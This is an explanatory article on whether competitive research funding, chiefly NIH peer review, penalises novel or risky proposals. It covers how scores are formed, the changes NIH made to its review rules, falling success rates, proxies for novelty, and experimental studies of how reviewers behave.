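# Conservatism and Novelty Penalties in Competitive Research Funding

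## How competitive grants are decided, and what novelty and risk mean

Governments give out much of their research money by competition. Scientists write proposals, a panel of other scientists scores them, and the funder pays for the best ones until the money runs out. The United States built the modern system in the late 1940s, and many other countries copied it. Scientists have long complained that panels prefer safe work to novel or risky work. This tendency is usually called conservatism, which doesn't imply that it is a mistake, since a funder may have good reasons for caution. Testing the complaint requires knowing how panels score proposals and defining "novel" and "risky" separately, because a proposal can be one without the other.

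Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH provided about 56% of federal research funding at American universities in fiscal year 2023, according to *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its standard award, the R01, funds one investigator's project, usually for up to five years, after which the investigator can compete for renewal. *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) reported that R01s made up half of NIH grant spending at the time.

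### An R01 application from submission to award

NIH first sends an application to a study section, a panel of scientists from the relevant field. At least three members read the application closely and write critiques. Each also gives it a preliminary score for overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), as NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) sets out. Overall impact means the likelihood that the project will have a strong and lasting influence on its field.

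The preliminary scores determine which applications the panel discusses, normally about the top half. After a lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025 left a backlog, NIH cut the share to between 30 and 35% in most meetings. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends the cut to applications going before the advisory councils in January 2027. Applications in the middle third are now labelled "competitive but not discussed" and can still win funding, while the lowest third drop out of consideration.

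For the remaining applications, the assigned reviewers open the discussion and may change their minds. Every voting member then privately enters a whole number from 1 to 9. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. In an example from *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13. The average hides disagreement, since a panel split equally between 2s and 6s produces the same score of 40 as one where everyone votes 4.

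Some study sections score more generously than others, so NIH also converts the scores of R01 applications into percentiles, where lower is better. *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from NIH's neurology institute (NINDS), explains that a percentile ranks an application against those the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings.

One of NIH's institutes decides whether to fund a proposal. Until recently, about half of the institutes set a payline, the score or percentile up to which they normally funded proposals. The National Cancer Institute's *Number of RPG Awards* lists its R01 payline for fiscal year 2024 as the 10th percentile, or the 17th for early-career applicants. NIH (2025) ended reliance on paylines from the January 2026 round. Staff now consider the scores and written critiques alongside the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage, the geographic spread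 of funding and the budget. An advisory council makes recommendations, and the institute's director makes the final decision.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to go further. Panels would still score applications, but applicants, programme staff and institute directors would learn only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or among those not discussed. NIH argued that scores are estimates that distinguish imperfectly between proposals. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that peer review would become an eligibility screen and that administrative priorities would gain influence. Comments closed on October 13. Giving officials more discretion could help or hurt novel research. They could fund an unusual proposal that the panel had scored poorly or pass over one it had scored well, and without published scores outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

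### What the 2025 framework changed

For applications due on or after January 25, 2025, NIH also reorganised the criteria. Reviewers used to give separate scores for significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, they score two factors from 1 to 9: importance of the research, which combines significance and innovation, and rigor and feasibility, which replaces approach. They also judge whether the investigators and their institution are adequate, but don't score them.

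Innovation therefore no longer has its own score. Reviewers still ask whether a project uses novel concepts or methods, but the guidance adds that a project without any may be critically important to its field. Feasibility remains prominent in the second factor, but where it is in doubt, reviewers should consider whether "the uncertainty is balanced by the potential for major advances".

The effect of this concession depends on how much weight reviewers give it, which NIH leaves up to them. The overall impact score is not a sum or average of the factor scores. In *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, the economists Stephan and Franzoni (2023) suspect that panels give heavy weight to feasibility and convincing preliminary results, citing a 2010 NIH analysis. When one institute judged proposals on protein structure, the saying was "No crystal, no grant." NIH stopped scoring the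 strength of preliminary results in 2006, but the new framework still includes preliminary data as part of the scientific background, under importance. An applicant with an untried idea may therefore score worse on both scored factors.

NIH's stated aims were to simplify review and reduce the influence of an applicant's reputation, and did not include encouraging novelty. The change also makes it harder for researchers to check how much innovation counts toward the overall score, because reviewers no longer score innovation separately.

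### Success rates and up-front payment

The success rate is the number of competing applications funded in a fiscal year divided by the number reviewed. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports a rate of 13.0% for research project grants, which include R01s, with 8,161 awards from 62,592 applications. The rate was 18.5% in 2024 and 21.3% in 2023. For R01s and equivalent grants, it was also 13.0% in 2025, down from 18.7%.

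By early December, NIH had not published a success rate for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. Trade reports of the lowest rate in nearly 30 years rely on an estimate for 2025. Cummings (2026), writing for a grant-software vendor, took a figure of about 17% from the advocacy group United for Medical Research. NIH's own figure is lower, at 13.0%. Berg, a former director of one of NIH's institutes, reports in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that the rate had stayed at roughly 20% since the mid-2000s, far above NIH's 13.0%.

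Part of the fall in the success rate came from a 12.9% rise in applications. If applications had stayed at the 2024 level, the success rate with the 2025 number of awards would have been 14.7%, so the drop in awards accounts for about two-thirds of the decline. A change in how NIH pays for grants explains much of that drop. NIH traditionally pays for a grant one year at a time, and about three-quarters of its grant money is already committed when a fiscal year begins. In 2025 it began paying for many more grants in full at the start. A four-year grant paid this way takes four times as much from the current budget, so three other grants of the same size go unfunded.

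Suppose an institute has 400 units of money a year and each grant costs one unit a year for four years. In a steady state, 300 units go to grants from earlier years, and the remaining 100 start 100 new ones. If the institute now uses half of those 100 units to pay for grants in full up front, the 50 units fund about 12 grants instead of 50, and new grants fall from 100 to about 62. The loss is temporary, because grants already paid for need no money from later budgets. NIH defends the policy on this ground, and Berg concedes that this is partly true. Up-front payment took 16.2% of the money for new and competing grants in 2024 and 30.1% in 2025. Congress capped the share for 2026 at the 2025 level. Berg estimates that this would still mean about 970 fewer awards that year than the 2024 share would have allowed.

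The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) counts 15,680 competitive grants of all kinds for 2026, only 2% below 2024, after a fall of 19% in 2025. But applications were also at record levels, and the pseudonymous scientist DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, expected a success rate about as low as in 2025. According to the same post, NIH funds virtually every application up to the 4th percentile, down from about the 9th. When so few applications are nearly certain of funding, even a slight tendency to mark down novel proposals could decide whether many of them are funded.

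### Novelty, risk, uncertainty and disagreement

Novelty is how far a proposal's ideas, methods or combinations of knowledge depart from earlier work. Scientific risk is how widely a project's possible outcomes vary and how uncertain they are. Uncertainty in the strict sense means not knowing the odds. It often adds to risk, but a project can be risky even when the odds are known, if its possible outcomes differ widely. Disagreement is the spread of the reviewers' scores, so it describes the panel more than the project.

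Risk is also distinct from low expected value. Stephan and Franzoni propose that reviewers estimate the value of a result and its probability separately. A project with a 90% chance of a result worth 10 has an expected value of 9, and one with a 10% chance of a result worth 100 has an expected value of 10. These expected values are close, but the standard deviations, which measure the spread of outcomes, are 3 and 30. A reviewer who must give a single number cannot record that difference, and may mark down the second project because it will probably fail.

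Hypothetical projects show that novelty, risk and uncertainty don't always occur together. Suppose a laboratory proposes the first cell-by-cell atlas of an organ, using a protocol that has already worked on a dozen other organs. The atlas would be novel, but there is little risk or uncertainty about whether the laboratory can complete it. A large trial of yet another drug from a familiar class against Alzheimer's disease is not novel, but it is risky and uncertain because it could produce nothing or a treatment for millions. Screening a chemical library against a well-studied type of target is risky but involves little uncertainty, since earlier screens show roughly how often such searches succeed.

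Reviewers can agree about a project that has all the other properties. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects, one of which was an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Azoulay and colleagues recount that the reviewers unanimously rejected that one because they thought it had almost no chance of success. The work later earned Capecchi a share of a Nobel Prize. A funder that looked for risky projects among those with widely scattered scores would have missed it. Reviewers can also disagree about a project that is neither novel nor risky, such as five more years of data collection in an established cohort study, if one thinks the question settled and another thinks it vital. And they can give the same score because none of them can judge the odds. Three reviewers might each give a 5, for example, to a proposal to search, by standard methods, for an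 unknown infection behind a chronic disease.

### How researchers measure novelty and risk

Novelty and risk cannot be observed directly, so studies of funding use proxies. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews many of them. A common one uses a paper's reference list. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan look for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and give more weight to pairs that were harder to combine. Uzzi and colleagues instead calculate how common each pair is, and use the rarest tenth of a paper's pairs to judge whether it is atypical. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan find that novel papers are more likely both to become highly cited and to attract few or no citations, while Uzzi and colleagues find that the most cited papers are largely conventional, with a small share of unusual pairs. Both methods miss radical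 ideas in papers that cite the usual journals of their field, and both count unusual pairs of references that are unrelated to a paper's main idea.

Other researchers measure novelty by the age of a paper's ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya find the year in which each term in a biomedical paper first appeared, and treat work that builds on recent terms as more novel. This method counts the hundredth paper on a two-year-old technique as new, so it confuses novelty with fashion. It also misses the revival of an old idea. Where the terms come from the official vocabulary of the National Library of Medicine, a pioneering paper may appear before the vocabulary has a word for its subject. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers avoid this problem by searching titles and abstracts for words and combinations of words that appear for the first time. Their measures identify Nobel Prize-winning papers better than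 the citation-based measures do, though a new word can also be a new label for a familiar thing.

The disruption index measures how a paper is cited after publication. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. The index is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*), and runs from −1 to 1. With 60, 20 and 20 papers in the three groups, it is 0.4, because most of the later papers cite the paper without its references. The index cannot be applied to a proposal, and a novel paper that nobody cites gets no credit for its novelty. The index also depends on citation habits, since a paper with a short reference list gives later authors fewer references to cite and so tends to score higher whatever its content.

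A fourth approach compares new work with the investigator's own past work. Hill and colleagues find that a paper's impact falls steeply the further its author has moved from earlier work, and that this "pivot penalty" seems to have grown. But this approach measures novelty to the investigator, which can differ from novelty to the field. An immunologist who moves into a distant, crowded field to do conventional research would rate as highly novel, while someone who has pursued the same unorthodox idea for 20 years would not.

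The spread of citation outcomes comes closest to measuring risk. Researchers count the hits and flops among the papers of a group of scientists or grants, and treat a wider spread as a sign of more risk-taking. Because a single project has only one outcome, the method is of little use for judging the risk of any one proposal. Projects that fail completely often produce no paper, so the method misses some failures and makes risky portfolios look safer than they were. Franzoni and Veugelers report that novel papers take longer to become highly cited, so a count made after two or three years can record a slow success as a flop.

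Most of these measures require published papers, and outside researchers generally cannot obtain applications that NIH rejected. A few studies have used the text of proposals, including rejected ones, so they can test directly for a novelty penalty, meaning a lower score or chance of funding for a more novel proposal, other things being equal. A risk penalty is harder to establish. Stephan and Franzoni acknowledge that the evidence of NIH's caution relies on proxies for risk, including novelty. Novel papers do have more variable citation records, which gives some support for using novelty as a proxy, but a panel that marked down the organ atlas would be penalising novelty in a project with hardly any risk.

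## Why averaging reviewers' scores favours safe proposals

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on NIH's scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst. The safe proposal gets 2, 2 and 2, an average of 2.0. The risky one gets 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.33. Two of the three reviewers preferred the risky proposal, but a funder with a cut-off of 2.0 would fund only the safe one. With a cut-off of 3.0, it would fund both.

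One critic can outweigh two enthusiasts because the best possible score, 1, is so close to the cut-off. A reviewer can beat a cut-off of 2.0 by at most one point but can miss it by seven. If two reviewers give a 1, the average meets a cut-off of 3.0 as long as the third gives a 7 or better. For a cut-off of 2.0 the third must give a 4 or better, and for 1.5 a 2 or better. A stricter cut-off therefore gives a single critic more power. Buck (2022) recalls in *Reforming Peer Review at NIH* that Francis Collins, soon after becoming NIH's director, said the agency's tendency toward conservatism "invariably worsens when funding is very tight".

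A lone critic has less effect on the final vote of a study section, because the section usually has 20 to 35 members. If 20 members give a 1 and one gives a 5, the average is still 1.2. But the assigned reviewers influence the other votes. In 2009, when NIH scored from 1.0 to 5.0, a member who wanted to vote more than half a point outside the assigned reviewers' range had to tell the panel (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010, *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*). If a panel of 21 splits as the three reviewers did, with 14 members giving a 1 and seven giving a 5, the average is 2.33 again.

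### When a wide spread of scores hurts a proposal

Averaging neither penalises nor rewards disagreement among reviewers. The risky proposal lost because its average score was worse, and it would have met the cut-off if the critic had given it a 4.

A wide spread of scores can even help a proposal. Suppose, on a scale where lower scores are better, that all three reviewers are certain to give a predictable proposal a 3, while each is equally likely to give a divisive proposal a 1 or a 5. Both proposals have an expected average of 3.0. With a cut-off at 2.0, the predictable proposal has no chance, but the divisive one succeeds if all three reviewers give it a 1, which happens one time in eight. With a cut-off at 3.0, the predictable proposal always succeeds and the divisive one succeeds half the time. Spread helps a proposal whose expected score misses the cut-off and hurts one whose expected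 score comfortably meets it. When NIH funds only 13% of applications, most probably stand to gain from a wider spread.

A penalty therefore needs further conditions. It can arise if a proposal's expected score is good enough for funding, because a wide scatter of scores then mainly raises the chance of rejection. It can also arise because the scale limits how good a score reviewers can give. Suppose the two enthusiasts would have given the risky proposal a −1 if they could. Scores of −1, −1 and 5 would average 1.0, well ahead of the safe proposal, but the best score allowed is 1, and 1, 1 and 5 average 2.3. Finally, reviewers may deduct points for risk itself, or a panel may reject a proposal over any serious objection, whatever its average.

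The scatter in scores and the cut-off on praise matter only if risky or novel proposals divide reviewers more than others do. The evidence is better for risk than for novelty. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an experiment in which 605 experienced reviewers gave more scattered scores when mock review statements described higher risk. But Wang also cites a study of 49 journals that found reviewers disagreed about as much over novel papers as over others.

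It is also unclear whether an average discards anything useful. Carson and colleagues found in *Choose Your Moments* that biomedical researchers prefer to fund proposals with more disagreement among reviewers, which suggests they think it does. Wang tested this on 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference had rejected. Picking extra papers by their average score would have produced a mean citation percentile 7.75 points higher than picking those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. The second method did about as well as picking at random, which suggests that much of the disagreement is noise. However, these were finished papers rather than proposals, and mean citations reveal little about rare breakthroughs.

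### What one negative review costs

Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, examined how a single negative review affects a proposal's chances at the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the largest funder of social science in the UK. They analysed 4,144 proposals and 15,047 reviews from 2013 to 2018. ESRC reviewers score proposals from 1 to 6, with 6 the best. Among proposals with four reviews, the council funded 56% of those that got a 5 or 6 from every reviewer, but only 22% of those with three such scores and one of 3 or lower.

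Proposals with a weak review may simply be worse, so Jerrim and de Vries treat this gap as an upper limit on the effect of that review. For a closer comparison, they used the reviewers whom applicants were allowed to nominate. Nominated reviewers almost always approve, and 59% gave the top score, compared with 17% of independent reviewers. Proposals with two strong independent reviews and a strong nominated one had a 54% chance of funding, compared with 27% when the third review was a weak independent one. Among proposals with three strong independent reviews, the chance was 55% when the fourth review was a strong nominated one and 27% when it was a weak independent one, though only 44 proposals were in the latter group. Even this comparison may overstate the effect, because a weak independent review carries some information about quality, while a nominated reviewer's praise carries hardly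 any.

The study's figures suggest that a single critic hurt ESRC proposals by lowering their average score, rather than because panels punished dissent. Three strong scores and one weak score average between 4.0 and 5.25. Across all schemes, the ESRC funded 14% of proposals averaging 4.0 to 4.5, 24% of those averaging 4.5 to 5.0, and 35% of those averaging 5.0 to 5.25. It funded 22% of proposals with one critic, which is about the rate for any proposals with similar averages. The council also typically rejected proposals averaging below 4.5 before a panel met, including those with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2, which average 4.25.

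The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Whether a proposal gets a critical reviewer therefore depends a lot on luck, which also makes rankings near the payline unreliable. About 27% of independent reviews gave a 3 or lower. If reviewers' scores were unrelated, a proposal with three independent reviewers would have a 61% chance of at least one such score. According to ESRC's *Peer review process*, the council now typically uses three expert reviewers and rejects applications without enough support before the panel stage, so one critic can supply a third of the evidence.

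Jerrim and de Vries did not measure novelty or risk. Their figures show how much a critical review hurts a proposal, but novel or risky proposals are penalised only if they receive critical reviews more often than other proposals do. Buck asserts that novel ideas often attract at least one or two naysayers, but gives no count.

### Preliminary data as a filter

Many risky ideas drop out before averaging matters, because reviewers expect applicants to show that an idea already works. Azoulay and colleagues argue that NIH grants now work like prizes for completed research. A typical application has three aims, and they report that applicants have often completed two of them, but not published the results, before applying. The new grant then pays for experiments that will support the next application.

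Under this arrangement, an established laboratory can still try a risky idea with money from a current grant and propose it formally only if the first results are good. Capecchi tested his gene-targeting idea with money from a grant that NIH had awarded mainly on the strength of his other two projects. By the time a panel reads the formal proposal, the laboratory has already taken much of the risk, so some risky research can go into proposals that look safe. The arrangement does not help new investigators, who have no earlier grant to draw on, or laboratories with ideas that are expensive even to test for the first time.

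The filter works mainly against risky proposals. A novel idea can pass if a cheap pilot experiment succeeds, while a trial of a familiar type of drug may not, because no small pilot can predict the outcome. NIH's R21 grant funds early-stage work with up to $275,000 over two years, but Stephan and Franzoni report that its success rate was slightly lower than the R01's. They add that researchers use R21s to prepare R01 applications, so they have a strong incentive to produce publishable results quickly.

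### Discussion that dwells on weaknesses

When panels discuss applications, criticism may influence reviewers more than praise does. In an experiment by Lane and colleagues, which Buck cites, reviewers moved their scores further toward worse scores from other reviewers than toward better ones.

Review reports show a similar emphasis on weaknesses. In *Studying grant decision-making*, van den Besselaar, Sandström and Schiffbaenker (2018) counted types of words in the reports on 3,030 applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants for early-career scientists. Words of negation, such as "not" and "can't", predicted the scores best. In the first stage, an increase of one standard deviation in negation words went with a fall of 0.54 standard deviations in the project's score, while the same increase in superlatives went with a rise of only about 0.12. One panel wrote that success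 "would really change the field", but gave the project a low score because it thought the project would probably fail.

Van den Besselaar and colleagues conclude that panels search for weak points to shrink the pool. The panels had under ten minutes per application on average and rejected three-quarters in the first stage. But a reviewer who dislikes a proposal for any reason will write negative words about it, so the word counts cannot show that the search for faults caused the low scores. The panels also used the reports in their discussions, but the reports do not record what members said there. The study also found that proposals with more disagreement had lower scores, but it measured disagreement by dividing the spread of scores by their average, so a low average raises the measure even when the spread stays the same.

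NIH figures suggest that the effect of discussion is small. Martin and colleagues compared scores before and after discussion for 1,395 R01 applications. Scores got worse for 51% of them and better for 45%, and the average worsened only from 1.76 to 1.80 on the old scale. The difference was clearer among large changes, with the final score worse than every assigned reviewer's preliminary score for 12.5% of applications and better than all of them for 7.3%. Other studies estimate that discussion moves only 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line, according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*. These studies don't separate novel or risky applications from the rest, so they don't show whether discussion hurts those applications more.

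### Ideas that applicants never submit

Applicants know what panels like, so some don't submit their riskier ideas. Even a slight penalty for risk could therefore have a large effect. Suppose every applicant has a safe idea and a risky one, finds them equally attractive, and has time to write up only one. If panels fund 13% of the safe proposals and would fund 12% of the risky ones, every applicant should submit the safe idea, and a penalty of one percentage point would remove all the risky ideas from the competition.

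There is some survey evidence of such self-censorship. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private programme for Covid-19 research. Asked what they would do with steadier and unconstrained funding at their current level, 78% said they would change their research direction "a lot". Changing direction need not mean taking more risks, but 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely, which is more telling. Both figures describe intentions, and the recipients of emergency grants may not be typical scientists.

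Self-censorship also makes a penalty harder to detect. If only the most confident applicants submit risky proposals, those proposals may be unusually good and score as well as safe ones. A researcher comparing the scores would then find no penalty, even though fear of a penalty had kept most risky ideas from being submitted.

### Gross and Bergstrom's model

Gross and Bergstrom offer a reason for applicants to hold back even when reviewers are rational and have nothing against risk. Their model starts from the premise that an experiment is valuable if it changes what scientists believe. Before the result is known, its value is a sum over the possible results:

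value = sum of (probability of each result × value of the change in beliefs it would cause)

A scientist who plans to publish uses their own probabilities to predict a result, and the journal's referees later judge how far that result changes beliefs in the field. The scientist can therefore benefit from a belief that others don't share. Reviewers of a grant proposal have no result to judge, so they use their own probabilities, and the applicant's private confidence does not count.

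In the paper's main example, a decisive experiment would show whether there is life on Mars. 70% of researchers think there is none, 30% think there is, and all are nearly certain. Learning the truth is worth 1 to those it surprises and 0 to everyone else. A scientist who believes in Martian life expects to surprise 70% of the field, so the experiment is worth 0.7 to them as a publication. A sceptic expects to surprise 30%, so it is worth 0.3 to them. If grant reviewers consider only what they themselves would learn, they value the experiment at 0, because each expects to be proved right. If they consider what the field would learn, 70% of them value it at 0.3 and 30% at 0.7, which averages 0.42. The believer therefore does worse with a grant panel than with a journal, while the sceptic may do better.

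A second calculation shows why panels and applicants favour different questions. Let *p* be the applicant's probability that a claim is true and *r* the probability that everyone else gives it. Under the scoring rule in Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, an experiment that settles whether the claim is true is worth *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² to an applicant who wants to publish. Reviewers use *r* in place of *p*, so the experiment is worth *r*(1 − *r*) to them. If the applicant is 90% sure of a claim to which the reviewers give a 10% chance, the experiment is worth 0.73 to the applicant and 0.09 to the reviewers. If the reviewers give the claim a 50% chance, it is worth 0.25 to both. So the applicant would rather test the claim that reviewers think unlikely, but has a better chance of a grant to test the one they give even odds.

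When experiments are less decisive, applicants also avoid claims that the field considers almost settled, since colleagues would dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. In a simulation with varied beliefs, scientists who wanted to publish chose claims that the field on the whole doubted, while those who wanted grants chose questions on which opinion was evenly balanced. Applicants avoided controversies between confident camps if reviewers thought only about their own learning, but sought out milder controversies if reviewers thought about the field's learning. Gross and Bergstrom therefore see a use for panel discussion, which shows reviewers where their colleagues disagree.

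The model assumes that scientists update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, agree on how to interpret evidence and know roughly what their colleagues believe. It compares questions of equal importance, so a proposal with a small chance of finding an important treatment could still win funding. It treats each choice of project as a single decision and ignores strategic competition for a limited number of grants. It also leaves out effort. The Research on Research Institute's *Can scientific productivity be optimized?* describes a later model centred on effort, in which incentives to work hard conflict with incentives to take risks.

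A "high-risk" project here is one whose outcome the reviewers feel sure of, but the applicant disagrees. Reviewers in the model reject such projects and value an experiment most when they think the odds are even. This matches Capecchi's experience, but it penalises minority beliefs rather than novelty or a wide range of outcomes. The model also does not establish who is right. If the reviewers' 10% estimate is accurate, nine in ten such experiments will only confirm what they already thought.

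## Experiments on how reviewers judge novel and risky proposals

A novel proposal may score poorly because it is weak, so scores alone cannot show whether reviewers dislike novelty. Experiments partly solve this problem because experimenters can choose who reviews a proposal or what the reviewers see. Most of the experiments so far have used biomedical researchers.

### Novelty and expertise in a medical grant call

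*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment run inside a real grant call at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on an endocrine-related disease and received 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. The best 12 won $2,500 each and became the basis for a second call with $1 million in seed grants.

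The team recruited 142 of the school's faculty, about a third of whom had published on the disease, and gave each a randomly chosen block of 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers worked alone and did not see the applicants' names. They scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, with 10 as the best score, whereas NIH's best score is 1.

A librarian tagged each proposal with about 12 keywords from the National Library of Medicine's vocabulary. To measure intellectual distance, the team compared a proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. They treated each set as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per keyword, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two:

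cosine = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (length of one vector × length of the other)

The cosine is 0 if the reviewer has never published on any of the proposal's keywords, and approaches 1 as the reviewer's keywords and the proposal's become more similar. The team then ranked all the reviewer-proposal pairs from closest to most distant.

Novelty was the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that appeared in no earlier paper in the PubMed database. A proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 11 of them are new, the share is one-sixth. Unlike distance, novelty doesn't depend on who reads the proposal. A routine heart study is distant from a hormone specialist's expertise without being novel.

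Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. Scores rose steadily with the distance between reviewer and proposal, by about 1.1 points from the closest pair to the most distant, or 0.9 points after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was and how well each proposal did overall. This is a large effect given that the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. The team assigned proposals at random, so the effect cannot be due to specialists receiving worse ones.

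More novel proposals also got lower scores. After statistical adjustments, the score fell by 2.7 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel. But scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty. Reviewers apparently wanted some novelty but marked proposals down for a lot of it. In an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) estimated that one extra standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal by about seven places in the ranking of 150. They attributed only a minority of the penalty to doubts about feasibility.

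The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the applicant's publications and citations, the topic, and features such as the number of figures. Without these adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding adjustments generally made the penalty larger, which they take as a sign that unmeasured differences in quality did not create it. But the small unadjusted penalty also means that novel proposals scored about as well as others in the actual competition, and that the penalty appears only when their scores are compared with the higher ones the model predicts for them.

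The sample was also small. The team had the data for these adjustments for only 689 pairs, or about 49 proposals with 14 reviewers each. Each proposal has a single novelty value, so the estimate rests on about 49 independent cases, and its standard error probably understates the uncertainty.

### Possible reasons for the novelty penalty

Boudreau and colleagues tested whether reviewers were protecting their own interests. Reviewers who did so should have treated novel proposals differently when they were close to their own work, since those proposals are the most likely rivals. The team found no such pattern, and no difference between senior and junior reviewers or between men and women.

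They also tested whether reviewers were simply less sure about unfamiliar work. If so, scores for novel or distant proposals would have varied more, but the spread was about the same at every level of novelty and distance. Averaging the scores therefore did not particularly disadvantage novel proposals here.

The team favours a third explanation, that reviewers have limited ability to process information. Specialists notice more flaws in work they know well, and all reviewers misjudge ideas that don't fit their existing knowledge. But the results are compatible with a dislike of unknown odds, and the team could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. They doubt this because novel projects should also vary more in quality, and accurate reviewers would then have given them more varied scores. This argument holds only if reviewers can tell in advance which novel projects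 will succeed. Otherwise, accurate reviewers would give them all similarly low scores.

Specialists may not be as harsh at NIH. Boudreau and colleagues point to a study by the economist Danielle Li, who found that NIH panels were more likely to fund applicants who cited the panel's members. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the proposals together, so specialists' loyalty to their field could outweigh their tendency to find flaws.

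### What reviewers do after seeing others' scores

In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) studied how reviewers respond to each other. They used two competitions at an American medical school, one for computational approaches to health problems and one for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in the human body. The first awarded $10,000 in small prizes and the second $250,000 in grants. In all, 369 reviewers assessed 97 proposals.

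Each reviewer scored a proposal online, with higher scores being better, and then saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers. In the first competition the range was always above or below the reviewer's own score, and in the second it was randomly set to 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The reviewer could then change the score.

Reviewers who saw worse scores lowered their own by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw better scores raised theirs by 0.45, compared with reviewers who saw a range that included their own score. Reviewers in the second competition also explained their decisions. Those who saw worse scores wrote more about the proposal itself, mostly about its weaknesses, while those who saw better or similar scores were more likely to write that they trusted their own judgement or agreed with the others.

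The difference between 0.76 and 0.45 may exaggerate the asymmetry because the two groups contain different reviews. Reviewers who start near the top of the scale can hardly see a better range, and those who start near the bottom can hardly see a worse one. Among reviews with middling first scores, where reviewers could have seen either, they lowered their scores by 0.63 points and raised them by 0.56. Further adjustments widen this gap to between 0.16 and 0.40 points, but the standard errors are large enough that chance could explain it.

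Lane and colleagues also looked at 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to contain the other reviewers' actual average score. Reviewers lowered their scores in 25% of these cases and raised them in 9%. The changes would have replaced four of the ten winners in the first competition and two of the five in the second.

Nobody knows whether the proposals that lost out were more novel than those that replaced them. Lane and colleagues call a proposal conservative if it has few weaknesses, and infer that sharing scores favours such proposals. They did not measure the projects' risk or outcomes, or compare the effect on more and less novel projects. A reviewer who lowers a score after a second look may also have found a real flaw. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), a study of conference reviewing, offers another explanation besides conservatism in its discussion of a similar experiment: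 grant reviewers generally expect to reach a consensus, so they may revise their scores to reduce inconsistency. That would explain why reviewers moved their scores toward the others' scores, but not why they lowered scores further than they raised them.

### Whether scientists value disagreement

In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked whether scientists would ignore disagreement among reviewers, as funders do when they rank proposals by average score. They recruited 313 scientists who had won NIH grants and asked each to rank the projects in four sets of four for funding. The titles and abstracts came from real NIH grants, but the experimenters assigned the review scores.

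Each project came with 30 scores from imaginary reviewers, the average score and a measure of the scores' spread. The experiment used 54 combinations of average and spread. The scores were unrelated to the projects' real merits, so a preference for projects with scattered scores could not arise merely because those projects were better.

The average score mattered most to participants. A one-standard-deviation increase in the average raised the chance that a participant chose a project by 18 percentage points, from a base of 33%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the variance raised it by 1.8 percentage points. Participants would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in return for one extra unit of variance. For example, with the scale reversed so that 9 is best, they would rank a project with an average of 6.3 and a variance of 9.5 above one with an average of 6.5 and a variance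 of 2.3, because the extra 7.2 units of variance are worth about 0.7 points to them and the average is only 0.2 points lower.

Replacing a middling score with the worst possible one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best one helped. This seems to conflict with Lane and colleagues' results, but Carson's participants weighed a finished set of scores, while Lane's reviewers had to decide whether their own first judgement was wrong.

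Specialists were more favorable to projects that divided reviewers. Participants whose own grants closely matched a project's keywords gave the variance in reviewers' scores about 16% as much weight as the average score, compared with 10% for a typical participant and almost none for those furthest from the topic. Specialists can therefore score proposals harshly themselves, as Boudreau and colleagues found, and still be willing to fund one that divides other reviewers.

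A second experiment tested the claim that tight budgets make funders cautious. Another 250 researchers chose four projects out of ten, and then had to drop one. Reviewers' scores tended to vary more for the project they dropped than for the three they kept. But when they could add a fifth project instead, disagreement among reviewers had no clear effect on their choice. So a budget cut may make funders more cautious without an equal increase making them bolder.

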